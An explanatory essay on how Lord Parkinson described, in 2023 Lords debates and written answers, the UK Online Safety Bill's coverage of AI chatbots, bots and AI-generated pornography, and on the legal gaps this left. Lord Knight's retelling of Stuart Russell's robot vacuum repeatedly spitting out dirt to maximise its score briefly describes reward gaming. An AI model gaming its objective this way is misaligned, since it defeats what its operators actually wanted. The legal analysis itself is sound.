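# Lord Parkinson on whether the Online Safety Bill covers generative AI and chatbots

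## What the Bill regulated, and the first answer on ChatGPT

The Online Safety Bill was the British government's plan to make internet companies deal with illegal material on their services and protect children from harmful material. It became law on 26 October 2023. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), puts full implementation at mid-2027. Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, a junior minister at the culture department, led on the Bill in the House of Lords. The letterhead of his *Letter to Peers* (2023) about the Bill gives his title as "Minister for Arts & Heritage".

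Ministers and officials had spent years designing the Bill, mostly with social networks and search engines in mind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about two months before the Lords began debating the Bill. Peers repeatedly asked Parkinson whether the Bill would cover what chatbots write. His answers depended on who controlled the chatbot and where its output appeared.

The Bill's duties and penalties applied only to companies in scope. In his opening speech of 1 February 2023, in *Online Safety Bill*, Parkinson told peers that these companies would have to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and put proportionate systems in place against it. Services that children were likely to use would also have to protect them from pornography, bullying and material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, could fine a company up to £18 million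 or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, and could ask a court to block a service.

### Three routes into regulation

Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* lists three categories of service in scope: user-to-user services, search services, and services that publish their own pornography. A service in more than one category has the duties of each.

Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as an internet service on which one user can encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. A service can meet this definition even if nobody shares anything, as long as it has a function that allows sharing. "Content" is also defined broadly, as anything communicated by means of an internet service, publicly or privately, including text, speech, images, music and data. The definition is restrictive in requiring another user who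 could encounter the content.

A search service is an internet service that is or includes a search engine. Under section 229 of the Act, a search engine need not cover the whole web, but it must let a person search more than one website or database. A search box that covers only a shop's own website therefore doesn't make the shop a search service.

Part 3 places the main safety duties, which concern illegal content and content harmful to children, on user-to-user and search services. The remaining route into the regime, in Part 5, is much narrower. Section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* concerns pornographic content that the provider (the company or person running the service) publishes or displays itself, or that someone publishes on its behalf. The provider's main duty is to keep children from encountering it. The government returned to this definition in July 2023, when peers debated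 AI-generated pornography. Because Part 5 covers only pornography, a provider whose own software wrote a guide to self-harm would not come under the regime by this route.

### When a bot counts as a user

The user-to-user duties depend on the idea of user-generated content, and so the drafters had to decide what to do about software that posts. Their answer was Clause 49(4)(b) of the Bill, now section 55(4)(b) of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The law treats a bot or other automated tool as a user of a service if it meets both of these conditions:

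1. the functions of the bot or tool include interacting with user-generated content; and
2. neither the provider of the service, nor anyone acting on the provider's behalf, controls the bot or tool.

If a bot passes, its posts are user-generated content, provided that other users may encounter them. A bot controlled by the platform is not a user, whatever it writes. Under section 227, a provider's employees and contractors are likewise not "users" while they are acting in the course of its business. The Act separates what a platform hosts from what it publishes itself, and posts by the platform's own bot count as what it publishes.

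A separate rule covers people who use AI as a writing tool. Under section 55(4)(a), content that a user generates, uploads or shares with an automated tool still counts as that user's content. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, a law firm's analysis, stresses that this rule depends on who applies the tool, not who controls it.

Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph encouraging the reader to stop eating, and a teenager posts it on a social network. The paragraph is now user-generated content, even though software wrote it, because a user has shared it where other users may encounter it. The network has to deal with the post under its child safety duties. The same applies if a stranger's bot reads the teenager's posts and replies with that paragraph, because the law treats a bot as a user if it interacts with user-generated content and the network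 doesn't control it.

Now suppose the paragraph stays on the chatbot company's own website, in a private conversation with the person who asked for it. The company controls the chatbot, so the chatbot is not a user. Nor is the paragraph user-generated content, even if the person asking could be treated as the user and the chatbot as their tool, because the definition also requires that another user may encounter the content on the service, and here nobody else can. The Part 3 duties therefore don't apply to the paragraph unless the company's service lets users share material with each other or searches websites.

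The words and their likely effect on a vulnerable reader are the same in each case. When the paragraph is copied into a post, the social network carries the duty, because other people may see the paragraph there. The company whose chatbot wrote it acquires no duty from the copying.

### The written answer of 17 February

On 8 February 2023 a peer asked the government, in written question HL5570, whether "predictive text engines such as ChatGPT" and Google's Bard were within the scope of the Bill as drafted. If they were not, the peer asked what else ministers would do to hold companies responsible for such software where children or vulnerable people were likely to use it.

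Parkinson replied nine days later. His four-sentence answer, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains neither a yes nor a no and does not mention ChatGPT or Bard. Much of the later confusion began with this answer.

Parkinson began with a general assurance that the Bill was "technology-neutral", so that it would be future-proof and keep pace with emerging technologies. At Second Reading, the Lords' first general debate on the Bill, he had explained the term as avoiding particular technological approaches that might quickly become obsolete. The Bill describes what a service lets people do, so it covers a new technology that lets people do the same thing, without any amendment. This is sensible drafting. Ministers liked the phrase, and Paul Scully, a minister in the Commons, was still using a version of it in October, in a written answer on AI and social media (Scully (2023), in *Social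 Media*).

It does not settle the question in HL5570, though. Technology-neutral drafting covers new ways of doing the things on the list, but not a technology that does something the drafters never listed. A person talking alone to a machine is a fair example. Parkinson was more guarded by the summer. On 6 July the Bishop of Oxford asked whether the Bill was now sufficiently future-proofed, and Parkinson replied that neutral drafting would help and that the area needed constant scrutiny (Church in Parliament, *Online Safety Bill*, 2023).

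Parkinson then wrote that the Bill would cover search services, as well as companies whose users can interact or post content for others. This is a fair summary of two of the three routes, but it leaves out pornography from the provider. "Companies" is also imprecise, because the Act regulates services. Google's search engine is plainly a search service, but that doesn't mean everything else Google runs is regulated, and the question was about particular products.

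The next sentence of the answer put content from AI bots in scope "where it interacts with user-generated content, such as on Twitter". This is recognisably the first condition of the bot test, but slightly garbled, because the statute requires the bot itself, rather than its content, to interact with user-generated content. The answer omitted the second condition, under which a bot does not count as a user if the provider controls it. That condition mattered most for a question about ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own service.

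Finally, search services with AI-powered features would be subject to the search duties. This was the firmest part of the answer. Microsoft had just put OpenAI's technology into Bing, which was still a search engine after it gained a chatbot. In February 2023 ChatGPT composed its replies from a trained model without searching live websites, so it was hard to describe as a search service. Whether Bard counted as one would have depended on how Google built it, as Google had announced it but not yet opened it to the public.

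### "AI chatbots to be subject to UK Online Safety Bill"

Following a story in The Telegraph, the press reported something simpler. Information Age's *AI chatbots to be subject to UK Online Safety Bill* reported that content from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard would fall within the Bill's scope, and that companies might face penalties if harmful material such as self-harm content reached young users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-like chatbots to fall into scope of UK law* had a similar headline, but the article was more careful and connected the news to social media platforms and search engines that were building chatbots into their services.

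Both outlets quoted Parkinson's sentence on bots in full, including its condition about user-generated content, so an attentive reader could have noticed that the headline went further than the minister had. But neither quoted his sentence limiting the Bill's scope to search services and services where users share content or interact. Without that sentence, "technology-neutral" is followed directly by "content generated by artificial intelligence 'bots' is in scope", which reads like a promise to regulate chatbots in general.

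Parkinson shares the blame with the journalists. The question named two chatbots and he replied with a list of things that were in scope, which most people would take as a yes. Yet none of the items on his list fitted ChatGPT as it then was, a website where one person typed and a machine replied. No other user could encounter the reply on the service, there was no user-generated content of the Twitter kind for the bot to interact with, and there was no web search. An accurate short answer would have been "probably not, unless it adds one of these features". Saying so would have obliged Parkinson to address the second half of the question, about what other measures the government would take, but his reply offered none.

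The gap was still visible in November 2025, when the government received a written question specifically about AI chatbot conversations that involved no online search. Lloyd (2025) answered for the government in *Internet*, pointing to chatbots that let users share content with one another and chatbots that search live websites. Parkinson had named the same two routes in 2023, and a private conversation without a search fits neither.

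### What Parkinson had already told Lord Sarfraz

On 1 February, a week before the peer tabled HL5570, Parkinson had stated the missing condition in the Lords in reply to a Conservative colleague.

Lord Sarfraz, who declared an interest as a technology investor, had warned at Second Reading that Parliament risked "regulating the past". Part of his speech was about virtual-reality worlds, where an adult with a haptic glove could touch a child's avatar, and the rest was about AI. Sarfraz said the Bill defined user-generated content very clearly but was "completely silent on machine-generated content". He asked who would be responsible if an AI chatbot groomed or abused a child, the owner of the dataset behind it or the server that carried the data. He said he had asked a chatbot about this, and it answered that liability was "a complex issue".

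Clause 49 contained a test for bots, so calling the Bill "completely silent" was an overstatement. Parkinson effectively made that point when he closed the debate. He said the Bill covered the metaverse, and that companies would have to act where haptics enabled users to interact. He also said bot content was in scope where it interacted with user-generated content, "but not if the bot is controlled by or on behalf of the service". He gave the example of a customer service bot for a particular site as one that would be excluded.

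That account of both conditions is accurate, and better than the written answer he gave sixteen days later. The exclusion applies equally to a companion chatbot that a company builds, runs and offers to teenagers on its own website, which is much closer to what Sarfraz had described. The example of a bot that tracks parcels makes the exclusion sound trivial, since few people worry about such bots.

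Parkinson also did not say who would be responsible for such a chatbot. Section 226 of the final Act partly answers this by defining the provider of a machine-generated internet service as whoever controls the machine. Owning the dataset or the server would therefore not by itself make someone responsible. But section 226 only identifies who would owe the duties if the service were regulated, and a grooming chatbot in a private conversation might not be on a regulated service. If a stranger ran the same bot on a social network, the network would have to deal with the bot's posts. Peers pressed Parkinson on this difference in May, when he explained the bot test at more length.

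## May 2023: bots on social media and chatbots run by the service

On 25 May 2023, the ninth day of Committee stage (the first round of line-by-line debate in the Lords), peers tried to amend the Bill so that it explicitly covered machine-generated content. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, had drafted Amendment 125, which Baroness Finlay of Llandaff and Lord Sarfraz also signed. Kidron was on holiday and Sarfraz was abroad, so Baroness Harding, a Conservative who once ran the broadband company TalkTalk, moved the amendment.

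The amendment, printed in the House of Lords' *Ninth Marshalled List of Amendments*, would have added a paragraph to Clause 49, next to the bot test. Machine-generated content would have counted as user-generated content if any one of these applied:

1. creating or using it involved interacting with user-generated content;
2. it took the form or identity of a user;
3. it was illegal, or fell into the Bill's two priority categories of material harmful to children, or would have done so in another format;
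4. a user had helped to generate any part of it with a command, prompt or other instruction, "however minimal".

None of these conditions depends on who controls the machine. If a teenager had typed a question to a social network's own chatbot, the answer would have met the condition about prompts, and the network would have had safety duties for that answer.

It is less clear whether the amendment would have covered ChatGPT's own website. Clause 49 defined user-generated content on a user-to-user service, and Kidron's text did not change the definition of that kind of service. So a site where each user talks only to a chatbot might have stayed outside the regime even with Amendment 125.

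### The arguments for and against

Harding spent most of her speech on child sexual abuse. The official record, Hansard's *Committee (9th Day)*, shows that a government whip had school parties escorted from the public gallery during the debate. Harding said a specialist police unit had told peers two months earlier that offenders could now upload a photograph of a child they knew and produce realistic abuse images, or order a virtual-reality scenario featuring that child. Six weeks after that meeting, one of the officers told Kidron that the technology had already advanced a generation.

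Harding called the amendment "very modest" and expected Parkinson to say that the Bill already covered everything in it. If so, she wanted him to explain how, in enough detail for "a future court of law" to follow. Otherwise, she would ask the House to add the amendment to the Bill. His explanation could matter in court because, since Pepper v Hart in 1992, British courts have been able to consult a minister's statements to Parliament when the wording of an Act is ambiguous.

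She also asked whether a person or an automated process making abuse material at scale, with no user-to-user functions, would be outside the Bill's scope.

Baroness Fox of Buckley, a non-affiliated peer, opposed the amendment. She argued that if the Bill treated AI-generated content as user-generated, only large technology companies would have the lawyers and engineers to carry on without "crippling liability". She said British users might also lose access to new products, just as people in the European Union could not then use Google's Bard because of EU data protection law. She worried that start-ups such as DeepMind would leave the country, and complained that peers discussed AI only as a danger when it might give everyone a GP in their pocket or an expert tutor in every subject. She noted that peers had been much keener on AI when the proposal was to use it to scan encrypted messages.

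Fox's point about liability has some force against the condition on prompts, because almost everything software produces begins with someone's instruction. A small discussion forum with a translation button, for example, would have had duties for the translations. But the amendment would have put duties only on services the Bill already regulated, not on everyone who builds an AI model. Fox's examples were also weaker than her principle. Bard was delayed in the EU rather than banned, since Google opened it to users there that July, and Google owns DeepMind and can afford lawyers for it.

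### Parkinson's reply

Parkinson refused the amendment on the ground that the Bill already did the work. He repeated that it was technology-neutral and then, unlike in his written answer of February, went through the cases. These were in scope:

- malicious bots that abuse users on a social media platform, and other bots that interact with users' posts, as on Twitter;
- content from tools such as ChatGPT, when users share it on a regulated service;
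- virtual and augmented reality platforms, including the metaverse, where users can encounter content from other users;
- search services with AI-powered features, which would have the search duties.

One thing was out of scope:

- a bot that the service provider controls, "such as a customer service chatbot".

This was his clearest statement so far, and it included the exclusion. He then said he hoped it would reassure Harding that the Bill satisfied the intent of Amendment 125, which was an overstatement. The Bill did cover a stranger's bot posing as a user. But it covered an answer from ChatGPT only after somebody had shared it, whereas Kidron's text would have counted prompted content on a user-to-user service from the start. Kidron's text would also have covered illegal or harmful machine-generated content whoever ran the machine, which the exclusion prevented the Bill from doing.

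Parkinson answered Harding's question about a generator with no user-to-user functions only indirectly. He said AI-generated content that amounted to a child sexual exploitation or abuse offence would be subject to the illegal content duties, and that "regulated providers" would have to remove it. He added that possessing or distributing altered images that appear to be indecent photographs of children was already a serious crime. A generator with no user-to-user functions is not a regulated service, so he was relying on the police to deal with that case.

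Lorna Woods and Alexandros Antoniou, media law academics at the University of Essex, examined the assurance about virtual reality a month later in *The Metaverse and Machine Generated Content* (2023). They separate three questions that the phrase "in scope" combines: whether the Bill regulates the service, whether it regulates the particular content, and whether the provider has to act on that content. A virtual world where users meet is plainly a user-to-user service, but its scenery probably comes from the provider and so is not user-generated content. Their example is a virtual playground for children with a strip club as the backdrop, including an explicit window display. The provider would have had to act if a user had built the club. If the provider had built it, Woods and Antoniou could not easily see what would make the provider responsible, unless the display broke the criminal law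 or came under the Bill's separate pornography rules.

Woods and Antoniou were unsure about the middle case, where a user's action in a game triggers a response that the provider has programmed. They asked whether the user has generated that content, and whether it matters that the user could choose only from a short menu. A chatbot's reply to a prompt raises much the same difficulty, except that the provider has not written the reply in advance.

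Their remaining question, about the duty to act, had already come up in the debate. Baroness Berridge described an office meeting in the metaverse in which a colleague's avatar slaps hers and she feels it through a haptic suit. She doubted that this was a crime, since assault requires force against a person and harassment requires a course of conduct. Parkinson said it would depend on the circumstances and offered to write to her. If no offence has taken place, a platform's illegal content duties do not apply, even if the platform is in scope.

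### The "low risk" exclusion

Parkinson justified leaving out bots that the provider controls on the grounds that a customer service chatbot was low risk, so regulating it would be disproportionate.

The exclusion makes sense for customer service chatbots. A shop's bot deals with refunds and delivery dates, the shop wants it to stick to those subjects, and few teenagers talk to it for long. But neither Clause 49(4)(b) nor the version enacted in the *Online Safety Act 2023* limits the exclusion to low-risk bots.

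The same rule excludes a general-purpose chatbot on its maker's own website, but Parkinson's reason doesn't fit that case. Such a chatbot will discuss almost any subject, including dieting, sex and self-harm, with anyone for as long as they like. Its maker can train it to avoid some answers but cannot list in advance what it will write. If the shop's bot is out of scope because it is low risk, someone ought to assess the risk of the general-purpose chatbot, but the Bill had no stage for doing this when a service had no user-to-user or search function.

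The rule can also err by covering low-risk bots. Suppose a hobbyist runs a bot that replies to people's posts on a social network with tomorrow's weather. The bot interacts with user-generated content and the network doesn't control it, so its forecasts come within the regime. If the rule is meant to separate high risk from low, it is hard to explain why it covers the weather bot but not the companion chatbot.

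In May Parkinson relied on risk, but he had a better argument available. A company that runs its own bot is arguably the publisher of what the bot writes, and the ordinary law already deals with publishers. He relied on a version of this in July. His May explanation would not have been much use to Harding's future court, because the words about control are reasonably clear and a judge would have little reason to consult Hansard. A parent who argued that a dangerous chatbot must be covered, because the minister had only meant to exclude safe ones, would probably lose.

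Harding raised the problem with the example in her closing speech, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces. She said she did not really understand "the technical difference between a customer service bot and other bots". She was slightly worried that the Bill was carving out one specific type of bot, and suspected there might be others in future.

She was right that there is no technical difference, since the same model can answer questions about parcels on one site and act as a teenager's companion on another. But the exclusion was already wider than she feared, because it covered every type of bot the provider controlled. Harding said she was encouraged by what Parkinson had put on the record, asked for further talks before Report stage (the second round of line-by-line debate), and withdrew the amendment.

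### Who is responsible for what a bot does

Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat who had worked on policy at Facebook, raised what he called the hardest question, about agency. He said that when something illegal happens, the law normally looks for "a controlling mind", and that ordinary bots have one. For example, people in Russia had built and sent out the bots that spread Russian disinformation during an American election.

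Allan then described a case with no such person, in which an AI system produces something illegal that neither its user nor its developer intended. The user can show what they asked for, and the developer can show how they coded the system. Nobody can fine or imprison the AI. Its developer can retrain it or turn it off, as Allan said Sam Altman could turn off ChatGPT, but that leaves open who is liable for the illegal output. He also asked how bad things would have to get before somebody turned off a system that millions of people used and that did something illegal on a small number of occasions.

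Lord Knight of Weymouth, speaking for Labour, had tabled two amendments on a related point, based on what he called "a bit of a hunch". They concerned Clause 170, now section 192 of the Act, which set out how a platform should decide whether content is illegal. A platform has to treat content as illegal if the information reasonably available to it gives reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and that no defence is likely to succeed. A bot has no mental state that a court would recognise, so the platform considers the conduct and mental state of the person who may be assumed to control the bot, or of the actual controller if the platform knows who that is.

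Amendments 283ZZA and 283ZZB would have inserted "own or" and "owns or", so that the platform could consider the bot's owner as well as its controller. Knight wrote in his explanatory statement that, as AI advanced, it might not always be clear who was in control. In the debate he said he had asked ChatGPT to write him a Twitter bot, and it had done so and given him instructions. He also retold a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible. It spits out the dirt and picks it up again, because that maximises the total.

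Parkinson replied that the Bill could already deal with such cases. He said a platform might not know who controlled a bot, but it would often have evidence of that person's intentions, such as the circumstances in which the content was created and how the bot normally behaved on the site. The bot's owner and controller would also often be the same person.

This works for the bots that platforms deal with every day. If two hundred accounts created on the same morning all send the same threat to one footballer, the platform can infer what the person behind them intended without knowing who it is. It doesn't work for Allan's case, where the evidence would show that nobody intended the content. Knight's amendments would not have helped much there either, because an owner who didn't know what the bot would write lacks the guilty mind, just as a controller does. Having an owner to find helps the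 authorities, but the test in Clause 170 also requires intent wherever the offence does.

This affects users as well as prosecutors. The new offence of encouraging serious self-harm, which the government was then adding to the Bill, requires an intention to encourage or assist such harm. If someone sets up an AI bot to chat about football on a social network and it urges a stranger to hurt themselves, the platform may have no grounds to infer an offence, in which case it has no illegal content to remove. The child safety duties still apply if the user is a child, because they depend on the harm and not on anyone's state of mind, but an adult would not have that protection.

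The point remained open after the Act came into force. Taylor Wessing later noted that, under section 59(12), content from a bot can amount to an offence, but that this provision covers the conduct, not the mental element. The firm suggests that intent may be easier to attribute when a bot follows fixed rules than when it runs on less predictable AI.

Knight interrupted Parkinson to say he was also concerned about whether a bot was "out of control". Parkinson said it depended on what Knight meant, and offered to go through the issue in technical detail with worked examples. Finlay then asked how anyone could interrogate an AI about how it had reached its conclusions, as the police would question a suspect. Parkinson agreed that they should discuss that too.

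It was reasonable not to improvise an answer at the dispatch box, but the phrase raised a difficulty for the bot test, which excludes a bot only if the provider controls it. Read literally, the test might count a platform's own chatbot as a user once it had gone out of control. The more natural reading is that a company controls a bot if it runs the bot and can switch it off, whether or not it can predict what the bot will write. The bot test does not define control, but section 226(15) of the final Act, in *Part 12 Interpretation and final provisions*, has a rule of this kind for a limited purpose. It treats anyone who makes an automated tool available on a service as having control over the content the tool generates.

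Parkinson's *Letter to Peers* of 29 June followed up the eighth, ninth and tenth days of Committee but did not deal with bots that are out of control. It came closest in a reply to Finlay, who had asked about a person creating an algorithm that spreads content encouraging self-harm. Parkinson thought it unlikely that merely creating the algorithm would be enough for the offence, although each case would depend on its facts. Section 192(7) still refers only to the person who controls the bot and does not include Knight's word "own".

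### Reviews and horizon scanning

Peers had also tabled amendments to make Ofcom and ministers look ahead. Amendment 239 would have required Ofcom to report on future risks. Amendment 263 would have widened the Secretary of State's later review of the regime to cover harms from regulated services as a whole and whether the regime should be expanded or contracted. Amendment 286, from Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, would have required a review of metaverse-style services within a year of the Act and every five years after that.

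Parkinson said these would duplicate existing measures. Ofcom had broad horizon-scanning and information-gathering powers, was planning research into emerging technologies, and would have to keep its risk assessments and codes of practice up to date. Under Clause 56 it would periodically review how common and severe harmful content was for children on in-scope services, and under Clause 141 it would research users' experiences of regulated services. Ministers could add priority offences by statutory instrument. Clause 159 required the Secretary of State to consult Ofcom and review the whole framework between two and five years after the provisions took effect. That review would consider new technologies "such as AI" that might undermine the Bill. Allan asked whether it would also look at how the courts were treating new forms of online behaviour, and Parkinson said he believed it would.

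These powers are real, and Parkinson's concern about duplication was reasonable, but most of them concern services that the law already regulates. Ofcom could survey users of social networks every year under Clause 141 without learning much about what people were typing into a private chatbot. Adding a priority offence changes what regulated services must look for but doesn't extend regulation to other services.

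The horizon scanning and the Clause 159 review were better suited to finding a gap in scope, but they could only report it, and Parliament would still have to change the bot test. Most of the Act's provisions have been enforceable since July 2025, according to Taylor Wessing. Counting from then, Parkinson's window for the review runs from July 2027, more than four years after the debate, to July 2030.

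## July 2023: AI pornography, Snapchat's chatbot and content from the provider

By July 2023 the government had decided to change some of the Bill's wording on automated tools after all. On 6 July, the first day of Report stage, Parkinson introduced a group of amendments on AI-generated pornography. In his speech, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, he said the government believed that Part 5, on pornography published by the provider, already covered this material, but that the amendments would put the matter beyond doubt.

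### Pornography from the provider's own bot

The House of Lords' *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2023) gives the wording. These were the changes that mattered for generative AI:

- **Amendment 206** counted pornography as the provider's own if it appeared on the service through an automated tool that the provider made available there, such as a generative AI bot.
- **Amendment 209** extended Part 5 to pornography that a tool generates in response to a user's prompt and that only this user can see or hear, "no matter for how short a time".
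- **Amendment 276** added the rule on control that is now section 226(15), so that whoever makes such a tool available can count as the provider.
- **Amendment 153** added "or other automated tool" after "bot" in Clause 49's test for when a bot counts as a user. Amendments 285 and 293 made clear that "automated tool" includes a bot.
- **Amendment 27** counted the output of a provider's AI bot as "provider content", for the purposes of an exemption for services with very limited functions.

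The Part 3 duties apply only to content that another user may encounter, so they do not cover a private conversation with a chatbot. A provider could have raised the same objection under Part 5, but Amendment 209 rules it out in four lines. If a bot generates a pornographic image for one person and deletes it a second later, the provider must still keep children from encountering it. The government therefore knew how to write a rule for private conversations with AI, but it wrote one only for pornography.

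Amendment 210 requires the provider to use age verification or age estimation that is "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Under Amendment 277, asking users to declare their own age does not count.

However, Part 5 covers very little. It defines pornographic content as content that it is reasonable to assume "was produced solely or principally for the purpose of sexual arousal". This definition works fairly well for AI, because nobody has to establish what the machine or its owner intended. But Part 5 exempts text-only content, and Amendment 208 confirmed that text stays exempt when accompanied by emojis or a non-pornographic GIF. A companion chatbot can therefore write explicit sexual role-play for a child without triggering the age-check duty, which would apply if it generated a pornographic picture.

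Amendment 153 allowed a tool that isn't a bot to count as a user, but it kept both existing conditions, including the one that excludes anything the provider controls. Lord Allan welcomed the new wording because "bot" was largely a Twitter word and might be out of use in five years. He wanted to stop people from avoiding responsibility for material by building a tool to mass-produce it. That aim is sensible, but it concerns tools that people run on somebody else's platform.

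### Harding's questions about two chatbots

Baroness Harding, standing in while Baroness Kidron was briefly absent, welcomed the amendments but worried that Amendment 27 seemed to exclude AI bots that purely generate content, which she called "the opposite of what we were hoping to achieve". Kidron had signed Amendment 27 herself, which suggests that the group of amendments was hard to follow.

Harding cited a news story about a 15-year-old who asked how to have sex with a 30-year-old and received an answer "in forensic detail" that did not mention this would be statutory rape. (In England the adult's offence would be sexual activity with a child.) She asked whether Amendment 27 would include or exclude the service that generated the answer. She also asked about Snapchat's AI bot, which parents of teenagers were just learning to deal with, and whether the amendments would cover any harm it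 generated or only content that was entirely pornographic.

Parkinson answered that the amendments did not affect AI content other than pornography, that bots producing only text fell outside Part 5, and that the basis for treating a bot as a user had not changed. His answer agrees with the text of the amendments and means that neither of Harding's examples was covered.

The answer to the 15-year-old was written advice, so it was not pornography under Part 5. It was also not user-generated content under Part 3, assuming the company running the chatbot controlled it and nobody else could see the conversation. Amendment 27 did not change this, because the answer was already outside the regime.

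Harding's suspicion of Amendment 27 was still reasonable. It amended the exemption for services where users can do little more than comment on, review or rate what the provider publishes. Suppose a company runs a site where its AI bot writes stories and readers can only comment on them. Because the bot's stories count as provider content, the site can use the exemption. Amendment 157 made a matching change to Clause 49, so that comments on a bot's output would not count as regulated user-generated content either. These changes would not help Snapchat, because its users can message each other, and a website offering only private conversations with a chatbot needs no exemption.

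Snapchat is the more awkward example because the Bill clearly regulates it. A 14-year-old might have two chats open in the same app, one with a school friend and one with Snapchat's bot, and receive a message in each telling her to stop eating. Snapchat's child safety duties apply to the friend's message because it is user-generated content, but the bot's message is not user-generated, because Snapchat's owner controls the bot. If she forwards the bot's message to her friend, it becomes user-generated content. If the bot instead sent her a pornographic picture, Part 5 would apply.

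Even sharing the advice given to the 15-year-old might not have triggered strong duties. In another debate that day, peers discussed the government's new lists of content harmful to children. Amendment 171 put pornography in the top category, alongside material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Kidron, Lord Stevenson and Harding wanted to add sexualised material that falls short of pornography but is inappropriate for a child's age. Harding said she was "absolutely aghast" that the government had left it out, but the Act's lists do not include it. A social network would have had to treat the advice as harmful under a residual category, which covers content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children.

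### Clement-Jones and the environment the provider creates

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had noticed the same problem and had just tabled an amendment about it, too recently for it to appear on the day's list of groupings. On 6 July he warned Parkinson that he would raise it separately (Parallel Parliament, *134 Lord Clement-Jones debates*, 2023).

He supported Amendment 153 but had a different concern, about a person who encounters content the provider has generated automatically and then interacts with it in a metaverse-type setting "as if that environment were another user". He said the government had clearly thought about this for Part 5, but there could be a problem with Part 3.

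This description fits chatbots as well as virtual worlds. People talk to a companion bot much as they would to a stranger online, and the bot can flatter or pressure them in similar ways. The Bill dealt with strangers by placing duties on platforms, but it had no equivalent for bots.

Amendment 152A, which came up on 12 July, was less clear than the speech. According to the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2023), it would have added words to Clause 49, just above the bot test, so that user-generated content included "user generated or controlled characters and objects" that a user's own character interacts with in a shared virtual setting. The explanatory statement said the amendment was meant to "probe" whether the Bill covered certain harmful content in places such as the metaverse. Peers table probing amendments mainly to make a minister explain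 the government's position.

The wording has two possible meanings. If "user generated or controlled" describes both the characters and the objects, the amendment covered only things users had made or were controlling, most of which Clause 49 probably covered already. If the phrase describes only the characters, any object an avatar touched would have counted, including those made by the provider. The second meaning fits what Clement-Jones had said on 6 July. Even then, "object" would have been an unnatural word for a chatbot, and a private text conversation is not an environment where users interact with each other.

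Parliament did not adopt the wording, and section 55 of the Act contains nothing about characters or objects. Replying for the government to Baroness Finlay on 17 July, Parkinson said the Bill's broad definition of content could include avatars or characters "created by users". He added that a user-to-user service's risk assessment had to cover not only user-generated content but also how the service's design and operation might increase the risk of harm to children. This partly met Clement-Jones's concern, since a platform would have to consider its own design, but it did not make characters created by the provider count as user-generated content.

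Woods and Antoniou had set out the legal case for a gap three weeks before Clement-Jones raised it. They read the definition as requiring a user to be "the motivating force" behind the content, whether or not that user works through a tool. Content that the service generates without a user is therefore outside the regime, and so is a game whose players never meet, because no other user can encounter what happens in it. They applied the same reasoning to examples Harding had given in May of avatars of children in virtual reality. The regime might not cover these if other users could not encounter the content, regardless of whether it was illegal under criminal law.

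They also noticed that the safety duties in the Bill referred simply to "content", not to "regulated user-generated content". Read literally, this might have extended the duties to what the provider itself published. Woods and Antoniou treated it as a drafting glitch, since otherwise Clause 49 would have had no purpose. They are probably right, and Parkinson's statements on 17 July made the literal reading harder to argue, because a court that found the wording ambiguous and consulted Hansard would find the minister saying that the Bill does not regulate providers' own content.

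### Finlay's question about content that comes from no user

Finlay's Amendment 275A would have required Ofcom to report on behaviour facilitated by emerging technologies. Parkinson rejected it on 17 July, arguing, much as he had in May, that Ofcom already had powers to scan the horizon. He also gave a better reason for leaving out the provider's own content than his earlier point about low-risk customer service bots.

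Parkinson said the government had concentrated on user-to-user and search services because there was significant evidence of harm there and too little accountability (Parallel Parliament, *213 Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay debates*, 2023). He distinguished these services from content that providers published themselves, for which they were "already liable". If that content was illegal, he said, "the criminal law is the most appropriate mechanism".

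Finlay asked what would happen on unregulated services, where the content came not from a user but from "some random codes that are developed and then randomly incite problematic behaviours". Parkinson called the subject "rather technical" and repeated that providers of user-to-user services were liable for what they published. He said pornography was the exception because it posed a particular risk to children. He did not separately address the services Finlay had asked about, which had no user-to-user function.

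His argument is reasonable for an ordinary website. A newspaper chooses its articles and a shop writes its own product descriptions, so if either publishes something illegal, the authorities know whom to pursue. A social network can say that somebody else wrote the post, and the Bill was largely a response to that excuse. His approach is also at least consistent, because it treats a chatbot the same way as a human blogger. During Committee stage, Kidron had complained that the Bill would exempt a blog that encouraged readers to starve themselves, because the blog had limited functionality.

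But much of what the Bill protects children from is legal. Encouraging a teenager to skip meals, for example, is not normally a crime. If a provider's chatbot does it, "already liable" means very little, because there is no offence for which to prosecute the provider. The family might sue for negligence, but only after the harm had happened and at their own expense. Elsewhere, the Bill required companies to assess risks beforehand.

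Parkinson's exception for pornography further weakens his argument. Companies that publish pornography are also liable for what they publish, as he had pointed out in his letter to peers of 29 June, where he described Part 5 providers as publishers that "directly control the material on their services". The government regulated them anyway, because pornography is mostly legal and the criminal law does little to keep children away from it. That reasoning applies equally to material promoting eating disorders, which the government had just placed in the same top category of harm. It is hard to see why a provider's liability was enough for that material but not for pornography.

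### Could a prosecutor use the self-harm offence?

Parkinson's argument ought to be strongest for chatbot output that might be criminal. The new offence of encouraging serious self-harm is a fair test of it. Parkinson explained in the letter that a person commits the offence by doing a "relevant act" that is capable of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm and intending it to do so. Forwarding someone else's message can count as a relevant act.

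In the letter, Parkinson doubted whether people who merely create an algorithm would meet the first requirement, the relevant act. This does not directly contradict what he said in July, because he was writing about algorithms that pass material on to people who may be interested in it, such as a social network's recommendation system. A chatbot composes the message, and its provider delivers it on its own service. A prosecutor could argue that the provider has published the message, which is roughly what Parkinson's July argument assumes. It may therefore be easier to show that a chatbot's provider committed the relevant act than that the designer of a recommendation system did.

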